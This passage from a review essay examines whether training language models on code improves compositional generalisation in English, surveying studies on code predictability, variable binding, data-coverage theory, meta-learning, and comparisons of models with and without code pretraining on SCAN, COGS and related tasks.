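The first three lines define the function `twice`, and the last three lines reuse it with different arguments. Each time, Python *binds* the name `action` to the argument, so the same definition can double a walk, a jump or a longer sequence. The name `steps` has a limited *scope*, meaning that it exists only inside the function, and a `steps` elsewhere in the program would be a different variable. The last line nests one call inside another, so Python must work out the inner call before it can finish the outer one.

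The English command "Do the following twice: jump, then walk twice" has the same nesting. Each row of this table fills the gap in the row above.

| English | Python |
|---|---|
| Do the following twice: ... | `twice(...)` |
| jump, then ... | `jump + ...` |
| walk twice | `twice(walk)` |

Descriptive sentences also have nested structure. In "A hedgehog ate the cake on the bed", the bed helps identify the cake, which is what the hedgehog ate. In COGS-vf, the sentence becomes `eat(agent = hedgehog, theme = *cake(nmod.on = *bed))`, which looks much like one function call inside another.

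The code hypothesis needs more than this resemblance. It depends on four premises:

1. Code recombines a finite stock of parts in many ways.
2. Learning how the parts combine helps a model to predict code.
3. What the model learns also works on tokens other than those of code.
4. Natural-language tasks need the same operations.

### How varied and how predictable code is

The first premise is true of keywords and punctuation, which each programming language fixes in advance. But programmers keep inventing names. Casalnuovo, Sagae and Devanbu (2018), in *Studying the Difference Between Natural and Programming Language Corpora*, counted about 283,000 different tokens in 16.8 million tokens of Java, against 241,000 in an English sample of about the same size. (They treated the contents of each quoted string as one token, which inflates the Java figure.)

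These invented names may support the hypothesis. A programmer who coins `registeredStudent` then assigns it a value, passes it to functions and compares it with other variables. Training on code therefore repeatedly exposes a model to new words in familiar constructions, which is close to what lexical generalisation requires.

Real code uses a narrower range of constructions than programming languages allow. In *Analyzing the Predictability of Source Code*, Rahman (2018) represented Java programs as small graphs of connected operations and found that the most common 20% of these graphs accounted for 80.6% of all uses. If real code mostly puts new names into the same few structures, it should be better practice for lexical than for structural generalisation.

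Repetition is also a problem for the second premise. *On the Naturalness of Software* (Hindle, Barr and colleagues, 2012) applied *n-gram models* to code. These models predict each token from the few before it, by counting how often each short sequence occurred in the training data. After `for(i=0;i<10`, for example, the obvious continuation is `;i++){`, which a model can predict without understanding loops. The paper measured the models' uncertainty in bits per token, where each bit less halves the number of equally likely options. Uncertainty stayed at nearly 8 bits for English but fell below 2 for some Java projects. In both languages, looking back more than three or four tokens hardly helped. A model can evidently predict a lot of code from local patterns, without tracking nesting or scope.

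Some of code's predictability is trivial. Semicolons, brackets and other separators made up 59% of the Java tokens in Rahman's sample, and the code was less predictable without punctuation and keywords. But the gap in predictability between code and English widened when Casalnuovo and colleagues removed punctuation and function words from both, so programmers repeat themselves in content as well as syntax.

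Casalnuovo and colleagues also compared models that use different amounts of context. Adding a memory of recently used sequences to an n-gram model saved about 1.2 bits per token in Java and nothing in English. Switching to a recurrent network, which can use much more distant context, saved only another 0.15 bits in Java, compared with about 1.5 in English. So in Java, short patterns and a memory of recent sequences did almost as well as a network that could have learned longer dependencies. However, the network had a single layer of 300 units, and a modern transformer might find structure that it missed.

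These figures are also averages, and easy tokens dominate them. In `twice(jump + twice(walk))`, almost any model can predict the bracket after `twice`, but predicting how many brackets to close requires tracking the nesting. Once a model has learned the local patterns, most of its remaining errors will be on harder tokens, so the loss still favours learning structure, though perhaps only weakly and late in training.

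Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, found that a small transformer learned shortcuts before it learned to trace a variable's value. They trained it on 450,000 artificial programs, each with sixteen assignments and a final question about the value of one variable. For example, if `k=2`, `j=k` and `w=j`, then `w` is 2. These chains of assignments were up to four steps long, with irrelevant assignments mixed in. At first the model learned only that the answer was a digit, and got about 12% right. Its accuracy then jumped to 56%, mainly because it learned to give the number in the first or second line, which was often correct. It learned to follow the chains only after much more training, and then got more than 99.9% of the test programs right.

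To find out how, the researchers ran pairs of programs that differed only in the number at the start of the chain, and copied the model's internal vectors from one run into the other. They traced the number along the chain of variables by seeing which copies changed the answer. The model still used its early shortcut for many programs with the answer on the first line, and the general method had developed on top of that shortcut.

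This shows that predicting the answers to questions about code can teach a transformer to bind variables. It is weaker evidence about ordinary code, because the researchers designed their programs to make shortcuts fail. The test programs were also a random sample, with chains no longer than those in training, so the result provides little evidence about new combinations. And each training program ended with the value of a variable, whereas most source files contain calls such as `twice(jump)` without their results, so a model can predict the file without working out what the function returns.

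*Programming by Backprop* (2025) addresses this last problem. The researchers trained language models on the source code of programs without any examples of inputs and outputs. The models could then, to some extent, work out the programs' outputs for given inputs, and they did so more reliably when they wrote out the steps. Source code alone can therefore teach a model something about what a program does, at least if the model already knows a good deal about code.

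### From code to English

*Programming by Backprop* found that models learned a program significantly better from its code than from an equivalent description in English. This result can be read as evidence for or against the third premise. Code may be a better way to teach a procedure, or the models may have learned something that works only in the format of code.

Transfer from code to English is possible in principle because a transformer applies the same weights to every token. An attention layer that can find the value last assigned to a variable might also find the person that "she" refers to. But training does not force the model to use the same method for both, and it could learn a separate one for each.

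Training on code can improve performance on some tasks in English. In *How Code Helps Different Tasks?*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six models on a mixture of Python solutions. The average question-answering score rose for all six, by 0.6 to 2.9 percentage points, while the average mathematics score rose for only four. However, none of these benchmarks tests models on held-out combinations of known parts.

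The fourth premise is doubtful because English leaves much for the reader to work out. Casalnuovo and colleagues give the example "They saw the building with a telescope", in which either the viewers or the building may have the telescope. The grammar of a programming language rules out such ambiguity. Scope rules also determine which variable a name refers to. In "Emma told Olivia that she had won", by contrast, only context can show who won. Code also has no counterpart to idioms like "kicked the bucket".

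To test how much the difference in grammar matters, Casalnuovo and colleagues gave their networks the grammatical structure of each English sentence and Java program along with the words. The gap in predictability between the two languages shrank from over 3 bits to under 1. Much of the extra difficulty of English therefore seems to come from its less explicit structure. Code may teach a model how to combine parts once it knows the structure, but gives it little practice in choosing between several possible structures.

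The premise is more plausible for SCAN and COGS, whose artificial sentences lack this ambiguity. Training on code could therefore improve performance on these tests without helping much with ordinary English.

### Rival explanations for a gain

A model trained on code might do better on a compositional test without having learned anything about composition. On COGS, its score might improve only because it has practised code-like notation or closes brackets more reliably. Kim and Linzen found that transformers often produced malformed logical forms, so Petty and colleagues counted how many outputs had balanced brackets as well as how many were correct.

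Other explanations concern the training data. Programmers use tools that catch errors, and *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhao, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes code as typically less noisy and of higher average quality than web text. A model might benefit from any clean, regular text. For Casalnuovo and colleagues' networks, United States federal law and cooking recipes were only about 1 bit per token harder to predict than Java, while science fiction was about 4 bits harder. Laws and recipes would therefore make a useful comparison with code.

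Code also comes with comments, tutorials and answers to questions, which explain in English what each step does. Petty and colleagues suspect that this pairing of code with descriptions matters for tasks outside programming, and Zhao and colleagues attribute much of the reported gain in reasoning to such mixed data. In some studies, the model with code has also had more training. Petty and colleagues point out that in a 2024 comparison by Ma and colleagues, the model with code had trained on about 42 billion tokens and the models without it on about 26.5 billion.

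Finally, a model may write a program and leave the computation to an interpreter, the software that runs the program. A correct answer then shows only that the model could express the problem as code. Yu and colleagues gave their models no such tools for question answering, so this cannot explain the models' gains.

Several of these explanations could be true at once, along with the code hypothesis. That hypothesis predicts a gain on new combinations that is larger than the gain on familiar ones and that remains when researchers control for the other explanations.

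| Explanation | What it predicts that the code hypothesis does not |
|---|---|
| Outputs look like code | The gain disappears when the outputs are English sentences or use a notation unlike code. |
| Better-formed brackets | Fewer outputs have bracket errors, but the share of well-formed outputs that are correct stays the same. |
| Cleaner data | Equally clean and regular text gives the same gain as code. |
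| Explanatory prose around code | The gain disappears when researchers remove comments and explanations from the training data. |
| More training tokens | The same amount of extra text gives the same gain, and replacing text with code gives none. |
| Running the code | The gain disappears when the model has to answer without an interpreter. |

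## Theory of what training data must contain

Theorists usually model composition as filling slots. A *module* is a reusable part, such as an operation on strings, and a task puts one module in each of *L* positions, so *K* modules give $K^L$ tasks. Ten modules and ten positions give ten billion tasks, of which a training set can include only a tiny share. Ten well-chosen tasks are enough to show every module once in every position, because each task fills all the positions. Theorists study how many more tasks a learner needs, and which ones.

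In a smaller case, each of two positions can hold any of four operations, which makes 16 tasks. Applied to "cab", *reverse* gives "bac", *double* gives "cabcab", *sort* gives "abc" and *shift* gives "dbc" (each letter moves one place along the alphabet, and z becomes a). Suppose training includes eight of the tasks, with every operation appearing twice in each position.

| First operation | then reverse | then double | then shift | then sort |
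|---|---|---|---|---|
| **reverse** | training | training | new | same as sort, sort |
| **double** | same as reverse, double | training | training | new |
| **shift** | new | same as double, shift | training | training |
| **sort** | training | new | nearly the same as shift, sort | training |

Four of the eight remaining tasks are new only as sequences of operations. "Double, then reverse" turns "cab" into "bacbac", and so does "reverse, then double", which is in the training data. "Sort, then shift" matches "shift, then sort" for every string without a z. A learner could get these four right by reusing a function it has already learned. The other four compute functions that no training task computes.

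### New sequences that compute old functions

In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) call two sequences of modules *composition equivalent* if they give the same outputs for the same inputs. They trained small transformers on some sequences of operations and tested them on others. *Direct* models learned to produce only the final output, while *step-by-step* models also learned to produce the result of each operation.

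To prevent different sequences of operations from computing the same function, the researchers used six random ciphers, each of which replaces every letter with another according to a fixed table. Two different sequences of these ciphers almost never compute the same function. Direct models learned the training sequences but got 0% of the held-out ones right, even when a sequence had only two operations. Their scores became nearly perfect when the researchers added an operation that does nothing. "Cipher A, nothing, cipher B" computes the same function as "cipher A, cipher B, nothing", and a random split usually puts one version in training and another in the test.

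More natural operations, such as sorting letters or extracting vowels, have many equivalences of their own. Pruthi and colleagues varied the share of test sequences that had an equivalent in training. Direct models scored almost zero when no test sequence had an equivalent and roughly 80% when all of them did.

These figures depend on a strict standard, under which two sequences count as equivalent if they agree on just 1% of inputs. With a threshold of 95%, direct models scored 84% on the supposedly new functions. A researcher who removed only near-duplicates from a test could therefore mistake a model's familiarity with similar functions for composition. But the strict standard sorts hundreds of sequences into only 14 groups, and the sequences in a group often end with the same operations, so holding out a whole group may also hold out those endings. The cipher experiment is stronger evidence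 because it avoids this problem.

*Module coverage* is the extent to which modules appear in the same positions, and next to the same neighbours, in training as in the test. If module *m* fills position *i* in a share $p_i(m)$ of training tasks and $q_i(m)$ of test tasks, the positional mismatch is

$$D_{\text{pos}}=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\sum_{m} q_i(m)\,\log\frac{q_i(m)}{p_i(m)}$$

The mismatch is zero for the 16-task example above, because every operation appears in each position a quarter of the time in both sets. It becomes infinite if the test puts an operation in a position where it never appeared in training. Accuracy fell steadily as the mismatch grew, for direct and step-by-step models alike. Step-by-step models were nearly perfect on new sequences of the training length, but did well on other lengths only when these were close to it. Writing out the steps evidently removes the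 need for the whole function to appear in training, but each operation must still appear there in the right position.

Pruthi and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3-8B to predict the outputs of programs from LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark that contains several programs for the same function, written in different ways. Accuracy rose substantially when the fine-tuning data included other programs for the functions in the test, even after the researchers replaced the functions' names with random strings. It barely rose when the fine-tuning data included no programs for those functions.

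This result counts somewhat against the code hypothesis. Fine-tuning on programs mostly taught the model what particular functions do and hardly helped it with other programs, let alone English. However, pretraining includes far more code than this fine-tuning did. The programs also differed in length and the libraries they used, so Pruthi and colleagues do not claim that equivalence alone explains the gain.

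### How much evidence a swap needs

Those experiments varied the sequence of operations. *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2025) kept the computation fixed and varied its inputs. Suppose a learner reads that Ann's mother and Bob's aunt both work at the library. If it also reads that Ann's mother was born in Leeds, it might guess that Bob's aunt was too, on the assumption that they are the same woman. They might be two colleagues instead, but the guess is much safer if ten different questions have the same answer for both.

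Chang and colleagues call two fragments *functionally equivalent* if they share at least *s* contexts in the training data and produce the same output as each other in every shared context. The *coverage* of a training set is the set of inputs that a learner can reach from a training example by swapping equivalent fragments, repeatedly if necessary. Swapping gives the learner no basis for predicting the output for inputs outside this set.

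The questions about Ann and Bob are two-step lookups, with the form

$$t=f_2\big(f_1(x_1,x_2),\,x_3\big)$$

Here $f_1$ finds a person from a name and a relation, and $f_2$ looks up a fact about that person. Chang and colleagues used 50 meaningless tokens and filled both lookup tables at random, so that a model had no other regularities to learn. With 5,000 training examples, every test item that combined familiar steps was within coverage for *s* = 1. But a single shared context was not enough for the transformer they trained. With 10,000 examples, it learned items with many shared contexts much sooner than items with few, and its accuracy outside coverage stayed at chance. It needed about 20,000 examples, a third of the possible combinations of familiar steps, to get nearly all the test items right.

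Chang and colleagues also proved how the necessary amount of data grows. If there are *n* tokens, a learner that relies on swapping needs about

$$N\approx n^{\,c},\qquad c=2.5-\frac{0.5}{s}$$

examples, ignoring logarithmic factors. The exponent is 2 if one shared context suffices and approaches 2.5 as the learner demands more. They measured 2.26 in practice, which means that doubling the number of tokens requires almost five times as much data. For three-step lookups the exponent was 2.58, or six times as much. Models with 68 million and 1.5 billion parameters had the same exponents, so a bigger model did not make up for missing data. Training the model to write out intermediate results did help, and reduced the three-step exponent to 1.76.

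Swapping fails when one part of the input affects the answer by two routes, which Chang and colleagues call *path ambiguity*. "How much older than Ann is Ann's mother?" depends on Ann once to identify the mother and again for the comparison. "How much older than Bob is Bob's aunt?" may therefore have a different answer even if the mother and the aunt are the same woman. The learner cannot treat "Ann's mother" and "Bob's aunt" as interchangeable here, and has to learn about the woman separately for each relative.

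On a task of this kind, the transformer did not generalise fully even when trained on 50,000 of about 61,000 possible combinations. Its accuracy reached 96% after 36,000 passes through the data, but its internal vectors still grouped inputs by the combination of intermediate result and repeated token, not by the intermediate result alone. Writing out the intermediate result raised accuracy but did not remove the problem.

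### When generalisation succeeds

Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, obtained much better results with ordinary feed-forward networks. Each of their modules is a matrix $\Theta_m$, and a task adds several of them together, with weights $z_m$, to make a small network:

$$y=\Omega\,\text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_m z_m\Theta_m x\Big)$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and Ω is a matrix that all tasks share. The trained network receives *x* and a description of the task, and predicts *y*. In a family with 16 modules and up to three per task, its predictions explained at least 95% of the variation in outputs on held-out combinations, whether the description was a list of modules, an English instruction or a few examples. Larger networks generalised better, although they also had more room to memorise. The number of training tasks they needed grew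 more slowly than the number of possible tasks.

Compositional generalisation depended on which combinations of modules were in the training data. Every module had to occur, and the modules could not split into groups that never occurred together. If A and B only occur with each other, and C and D likewise, then different sets of modules can produce the same training data but give different results when A is combined with C. Very common modules did no harm, but performance dropped when some modules were rare.

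Redhardt and colleagues also proved that a network can handle all the tasks with a number of neurons that grows in proportion to the number of modules, whereas memorising every combination would take exponentially many. The proof does not show that training will find such a network.

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) also found that variety mattered more than quantity. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, they trained image classifiers on combinations of features such as colour and shape. Generalisation improved with a wider range of combinations, but not with more pictures of the same ones. They proved that two combinations for each colour and each shape are enough if the network represents each combination as the sum of a colour vector and a shape vector. The vector for a blue square is then the vector for a blue circle plus the one for a red square, minus the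 one for a red circle. String operations do not combine by addition, so the proof does not guarantee that two appearances of each operation are enough in the 16-task example.

Ahuja and Mansouri (2024), in *On Provable Length and Compositional Generalization*, proved that certain models must generalise if they fit their training data perfectly. In the simplest case, a model turns each token into a vector, adds the vectors and passes the sum through a final layer. Let the trained model be $\sigma(A(\psi(x_1)+\psi(x_2)))$ and the true function $\sigma(B(\phi(x_1)+\phi(x_2)))$, where σ is invertible. If the two agree on the training data, then

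$$A\psi(x_1)+A\psi(x_2)=B\phi(x_1)+B\phi(x_2)$$

If only $x_1$ changes, both sides must change by the same amount. So $A\psi$ and $B\phi$ can differ only by a constant $C$, and substituting $A\psi=B\phi+C$ into the equation gives $2C=0$. The model therefore treats each token exactly as the true function does, and gives the right answer for pairs of tokens that never occurred together.

Their guarantee for transformers has stronger conditions. Every pair of token values must occur together in training, though longer combinations need not. The model must be able to represent the true function exactly, training data must be unlimited, and the transformer must be a simplified one with a single block and no softmax in its attention layer.

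The guarantee fails for models with enough capacity, because they can represent a function that is correct on all the training data and wrong by a fixed amount everywhere else. This function has the same training loss as the true one. Large language models have a lot of capacity, but training will not necessarily reach such a solution, as Ahuja and Mansouri acknowledge. Redhardt and colleagues found that larger networks generalised better.

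Pretrained models also seem to need examples that combine parts. *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (2026) varied the number of two-step examples used to fine-tune Qwen3-8B. The share of two-step test tasks that the model solved at least once in 64 attempts rose from 0% with no such examples to 33.6% with 250. These successes covered 139 of 427 pairs of operations, so the model had not just memorised a few pairs. But it never solved a task whose outer operation was cropping.

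### Practice on thousands of invented languages

A learner might also acquire a general procedure for combining parts that it could apply to new parts. Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, directly trained a transformer with only 1.4 million parameters to do this, using the miniature languages mentioned earlier. They generated 100,000 training episodes, each with its own random grammar in which four words stood for colours and three were functions. In each episode, the network saw 14 study examples and had to answer ten new queries.

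In one such language, "wif" means GREEN, "dax" means RED and "wif blicket dax" means GREEN RED GREEN. The network must work out that "blicket" puts the second colour between two copies of the first. Remembering this won't help later, because "blicket" may mean something else in the next episode. A method for working out what words mean and combining them is useful in every episode, so this is what training reinforces. (Training on a series of tasks so that a model gets better at learning new ones is called *meta-learning*.)

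In a test, people answered correctly 80.7% of the time and the network 82.4%. Lake and Baroni also adapted their meta-learning method to SCAN and COGS by shuffling the meanings of words between episodes. The error rate on SCAN's add-jump split was 0.22%, compared with 99.27% for the same kind of transformer with ordinary training. On the lexical part of COGS it was 0.87%, compared with 6.08%. But the network got every item wrong on SCAN's length split and on the structural part of COGS. Lake and Baroni concluded that meta-learning works when a new episode resembles the training episodes, even if the queries are new relative to the study examples.

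In *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*, Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues (2026) found that only one of the standard test's 200 grammars had a form of rule that never occurred in training. Their replication of the network answered 95.2% of the test queries correctly but failed at some combinations of familiar rules.

For example, they demonstrated one function that reverses its arguments and another that keeps them in order, then asked for reverse, keep and reverse in a single query. When the inner part and the outer step were separate queries, the network answered both correctly 98.8% of the time, but it got none of the full queries right. It usually answered as if all three functions were the reversing one. The lengths and forms of the rules were all within the range of its training, so the condition Lake and Baroni had set does not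 explain the failure. It is not known how people would do on these queries.

When applied to visual puzzles, the method also seems to depend on practice at combining rules. *Compositional-ARC* (2025), by Willkomm and colleagues, applied it to abstract spatial reasoning. Accuracy on three-step transformations fell from 87% to 21% when the training episodes no longer demonstrated two-step ones.

### Whether programs can serve as practice

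All these conditions concern parts of a single domain. The Python call `twice(jump)` and the English command "jump twice" have no context in common, so no series of swaps leads from one to the other. More Python would improve coverage of Python but not of English. Comments and tutorials contain English and could supply some of the missing contexts, but pure code, without comments or explanations, cannot. If training on pure code improves composition in English, the model must have learned a procedure that works on both Python and English parts.

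Programs might provide practice in such a procedure, because they define new names and then use them. This is an inference from the meta-learning results, since Lake and Baroni did not train on programs. Their "blicket" rule is easy to write as a function:

```python
def blicket(a, b):
    return a + b + a

blicket("x", "y")   # xyx
```

The definition corresponds to the study examples, and the call to a query. Names such as `update` and `result` also change meaning from one program to the next, much as words do between episodes. A model that relies on what `update` did in another program may be wrong about this one, so it has to use the definition.

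The resemblance is only partial, because a definition states its rule, whereas Lake and Baroni's network had to infer each rule from examples, as a learner must in SCAN. Programs may therefore teach a model to apply rules more than to discover them. Programmers also tend to choose informative names, so a model can guess what `sort_by_date` does without reading its definition.

Most source files leave out the results of calls, but some include them in automatic checks such as `assert blicket("x", "y") == "xyx"`. A model can predict the last string only by applying the function or by guessing well. If programs work like episodes, code with such checks should improve composition more than code without them. Replacing informative names with random ones should also help, because the model then has to use the definitions. The meta-learned networks' results on COGS are another reason to expect larger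 gains in lexical than in structural generalisation. Nested calls might give some practice with structure, but probably only at the depths that are common in code.

Path ambiguity is very common in programs:

```python
def margin(price, cost):
    profit = price - cost
    return profit / price
```

Here `price` affects the answer both directly and through `profit`. A model that relied on swapping fragments would have trouble with such functions, so training on them might favour a more general method. However, Chang and colleagues used random lookup tables, whereas subtraction and division have regularities that a model can learn separately.

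Ordinary text may give similar practice, as Russin and colleagues suggest. A contract, for example, defines its terms and then uses them. So if practice with new definitions is what matters, code has an advantage only if it provides more of that practice or makes the consequences of each definition more exact.

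## Comparisons of existing models with and without code training

Researchers can test the code hypothesis quickly by taking two similar existing models, one trained on a lot of code and the other on less, and comparing their scores on the same task. This requires no new pretraining, but the two models usually differ in more than code. All the models in these comparisons date from 2024 or earlier, so the results provide little evidence about how well current models perform. Only two of the studies used SCAN or COGS. The others tested grammar, memory for changing facts, reasoning or decision-making.

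### Pretraining on code, text or proteins

Orhan (2021), in *Compositional generalization in semantic parsing with pretrained transformers*, fine-tuned several transformers on SCAN and COGS. T5 was pretrained mainly on English web text, CodeT5 mostly on program code, and mT5 on text in 101 languages, less than 5% of it English. Another model of the same design was pretrained on protein sequences. As a baseline, Orhan trained T5's architecture on each task from scratch. These models had about 220 million parameters each. Orhan also compared a German-to-French translation model with 74 million parameters to the same architecture without pretraining.

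The table gives exact-match accuracy in per cent. The *around right* split holds out commands that contain that phrase.

| Pretraining | SCAN, mean of seven splits | Add-jump | Turn left | Around right | Length | COGS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.3 | 0.0 | 67.6 | 18.1 | 7.5 | 32.3 |
| English (T5) | 65.2 | 93.6 | 55.2 | 38.4 | 13.5 | 83.3 |
| 101 languages (mT5) | 56.1 | 9.7 | 96.4 | 16.7 | 10.7 | 83.4 |
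| Mostly code (CodeT5) | 66.4 | 5.2 | 98.2 | 62.1 | 5.0 | 82.6 |
| Proteins | 32.5 | 0.0 | 79.2 | 2.4 | 11.6 | 16.1 |
| None, smaller model | 59.4 | 2.9 | 95.2 | 33.1 | 12.8 | 62.7 |
| German to French, smaller model | 70.6 | 62.7 | 83.5 | 45.0 | 15.0 | 83.4 |

Orhan concluded that pretraining on code helped about as much as pretraining on natural language. This holds on average, but CodeT5 and T5 succeeded on different splits. T5 scored 93.6% on add-jump and CodeT5 scored 5.2%, while CodeT5 did much better than T5 on "turn left" and "around right". On the length split, which tests longer commands, CodeT5 scored slightly below the model with no pretraining.

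The add-jump result fits poorly with the code hypothesis. If practice with programmers' invented names helps a model to use new words, CodeT5 should have done well, but it failed, doing slightly worse than mT5, which was pretrained on natural language and also failed. The German-to-French model reached 62.7% without any English in its pretraining, so neither code nor English explains the pattern across the three models.

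On COGS, the models pretrained on language or code all scored between 82.6% and 83.4%. The three-billion-parameter versions of T5 and mT5 reached only 84.1% and 84.6%. All these scores are below 85.7%, which a model can reach without any structural generalisation. A model that got 97% of lexical items and no structural items right would score 83.1% overall. CodeT5's 50-point gain over the baseline may therefore come entirely from lexical items.

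Part of that gain also reflects a weak baseline. Large transformers are hard to train from scratch on small datasets. Without pretraining, the three-billion-parameter architecture scored only 3.3% on SCAN and 15.5% on COGS, while the 74-million-parameter architecture scored 59.4% and 62.7%. CodeT5 leads this smaller model by only seven points on SCAN. Orhan also cites Csordás and colleagues, who greatly improved transformers trained from scratch with simple changes, such as rescaling the vectors that represent tokens. Pretraining may help partly by giving the network better starting weights, whatever the data contain.

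The protein models help test this idea because they also started from pretrained weights. Protein pretraining mostly hurt performance. At the smaller size, it lowered the average on SCAN by 11 points and halved the score on COGS. At three billion parameters, it raised the SCAN score from 3.3% to 28.9% but lowered the COGS score to zero. The content of the pretraining data therefore seems to matter, although Orhan had to give the protein models an English vocabulary and train its token vectors from scratch, which may have put them at a disadvantage.

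Comparing CodeT5 with T5 does not isolate the effect of code either, because CodeT5's training data contained some natural language and its pretraining tasks differed from T5's. Orhan's results do, however, agree with an earlier finding by Papadimitriou and Jurafsky that pretraining on Java helped models predict natural language.

### SCAN with worked examples in the prompt

*Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Schärli et al., 2022) tested OpenAI models on SCAN without fine-tuning. In least-to-most prompting, the model first breaks a long command into shorter ones, guided by eight worked examples. For instance, "look around right thrice" becomes "look right", "look around right" and "look around right thrice". The model then translates the resulting commands into actions in order, guided by 14 examples, and can use its earlier answers in the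 later ones.

Zhou and colleagues compared this method with a standard prompt, which contained only commands and their translations, and a chain-of-thought prompt, which explained each translation but did not break the new command into parts. These are the scores on the length split, in per cent.

| Prompt | code-davinci-001 | code-davinci-002 | text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.4 | 16.7 | 6.0 |
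| Chain of thought | 0.0 | 16.2 | 0.0 |
| Least-to-most | 60.7 | 99.7 | 76.0 |

The table doesn't compare a model trained on code with one that wasn't. A code model did best with every prompt, but another code model did worst, and text-davinci-002 was also trained on code. According to *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly* (Mueller, Webson and colleagues, 2023), OpenAI made text-davinci-002 by fine-tuning code-davinci-002 to follow instructions, so the two models had the same code pretraining. The gap between them must come from the later fine-tuning or from chance, which is possible because Zhou and colleagues tested text-davinci-002 on only 100 commands.

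The prompts also used Python notation to save space. "Look twice" became `"LOOK" * 2`, and a script expanded this into the full sequence of actions. A model trained on more Python might write such answers more easily, even if it was no better at combining meanings.

Even the 99.7% depends heavily on the prompt. With the standard prompt, code-davinci-002 scored below the 20.8% of Lake and Baroni's small recurrent network, although that network had trained on thousands of commands. Least-to-most prompting showed the model how to split a command, and Zhou and colleagues chose the 14 translation examples to cover every meaning in SCAN. The model still had to apply these examples to new and longer commands, and it made only 13 errors on the test set. In one, for "run around right thrice", it repeated the turn and run nine times instead of twelve. In seven others, it treated "after" as "and", which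 put the actions in the wrong order.

### Learning a grammatical rule from eight examples

Mueller and colleagues studied whether models pick up the right rule of grammar from a prompt. In one task, the model turns statements into questions. "The yaks near my salamanders have amused your unicorn" becomes "Have the yaks near my salamanders amused your unicorn?" Eight such examples fit two rules, one that moves the auxiliary verb of the main clause and one that moves whichever auxiliary comes first. The test sentences distinguish between them:

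- Statement: "My zebras that have admired the newt haven't observed the peacocks."
- Main auxiliary moved: "Haven't my zebras that have admired the newt observed the peacocks?"
- First auxiliary moved: "Have my zebras that admired the newt haven't observed the peacocks?"

In a second task, models changed verbs from past to present tense. For example, they had to write "The yak upon my ravens entertains her zebras", where the verb agrees with "yak" rather than the nearer noun, "ravens".

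These tasks resemble the structural part of COGS because the correct rule depends on how phrases nest. They are less strict tests of new combinations, since every model's pretraining data included many English questions. They mainly measure which rule a model adopts when the prompt is consistent with more than one.

Mueller and colleagues found that code-davinci-002 generalised best among the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models. Code Llama, which Meta made by training Llama 2 on another 500 billion tokens of code, did better than Llama 2 at forming questions and about as well at changing tenses. The researchers concluded that pretraining on code improves this kind of generalisation.

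Both comparisons have problems. The GPT-3 model, text-davinci-001, failed even on test sentences for which the two rules give the same answer, so its low score on the harder sentences may show only that it had not learned the task. Code Llama succeeded despite being smaller than Llama 2, with 34 billion parameters against 70 billion. But it had been through instruction tuning and Llama 2 had not, and the researchers ran Llama 2 at reduced numerical precision to fit it on one processor. Either difference could have favoured Code Llama. Training after pretraining matters in these tasks, because text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback, generalised worse than text-davinci-002 despite similar pretraining.

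The advantage also disappeared in a third task, determining whether one sentence follows from another. For example, "The lawyer was advised by the actor" does not imply that the lawyer advised the actor, although the sentences share most of their words. On pairs where the second sentence does not follow, Llama 2 got 68% right and Code Llama 69%.

Petty and colleagues found that training on more code lowered scores on English Passivization, which also involves rearranging sentences. They describe this result as partly in conflict with Mueller's. Both results could be correct, because Petty's models learned the task through fine-tuning, while Mueller's learned from the prompt.

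Some of Mueller's prompts worked through each sentence in Python, with variables such as `main_subject` and `main_auxiliary`. In a smaller experiment, replacing these names with invented words such as `wug` lowered code-davinci-002's accuracy from 97% to 76%, but GPT-4's only from 97% to 96%. The program works equally well with either set of names, so code-davinci-002 was relying partly on their English meanings. Extensive training on code had not taught it to treat variable names as arbitrary labels.

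### Tracking the contents of boxes

Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal (2024), in *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models*, made a more careful comparison by pairing models with versions that the developers had trained further on code, so that both models in a pair shared the same original pretraining. The models had to track the contents of seven boxes and state what each box contained at the end. A description might start with the car in Box 0 and the map in Box 6, then give instructions such as "Remove the car from Box 0" and "Move the map from Box 6 to Box 2".

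The table shows the percentage of boxes with the correct contents before and after the extra code training, grouped by how many instructions affected the box.

| Models | No changes | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 → Code Llama, 7B | 66 → 91 | 5 → 14 | 8 → 12 | 4 → 8 |
| Llama 2 → Code Llama, 13B | 77 → 96 | 25 → 61 | 16 → 33 | 13 → 25 |
| Llama 2 → Code Llama, 70B | 99 → 99 | 72 → 77 | 44 → 54 | 31 → 47 |
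| DeepSeek → DeepSeek-Coder, 7B | 72 → 97 | 8 → 58 | 7 → 34 | 5 → 24 |
| Gemma → CodeGemma, 8B | 96 → 91 | 46 → 54 | 14 → 22 | 9 → 14 |
| Random guessing | 41 | 18 | 13 | 12 |

If nothing happens to a box, the model only has to copy the original description. Some of the code versions were much better at this, so their overall gains come partly from copying. Both models in the largest Llama pair copied almost perfectly, so copying has little effect on their comparison. The code version's gain in that pair was 5 points after one change and 16 points after three, as one would expect if code had improved the tracking itself. At the smallest size, Code Llama was still no better than guessing once a box had changed.

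A box is a lot like a variable, since both keep a value until something changes it, so code might plausibly teach models to follow a series of updates. But this skill is different from handling a new combination of known parts, and Kim and colleagues did not hold out any combinations.

The comparison also lacks a version of each model with the same amount of extra training on ordinary text. Code Llama had trained on about 500 billion additional tokens and DeepSeek-Coder on about two trillion, so some of the improvement may come from the amount of training. Training models for conversation, without extra code, also helped. It raised the smallest Llama 2 from 5% to 36% after one change, while code raised it only to 14%. For the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 and for DeepSeek, code helped more than conversation training.

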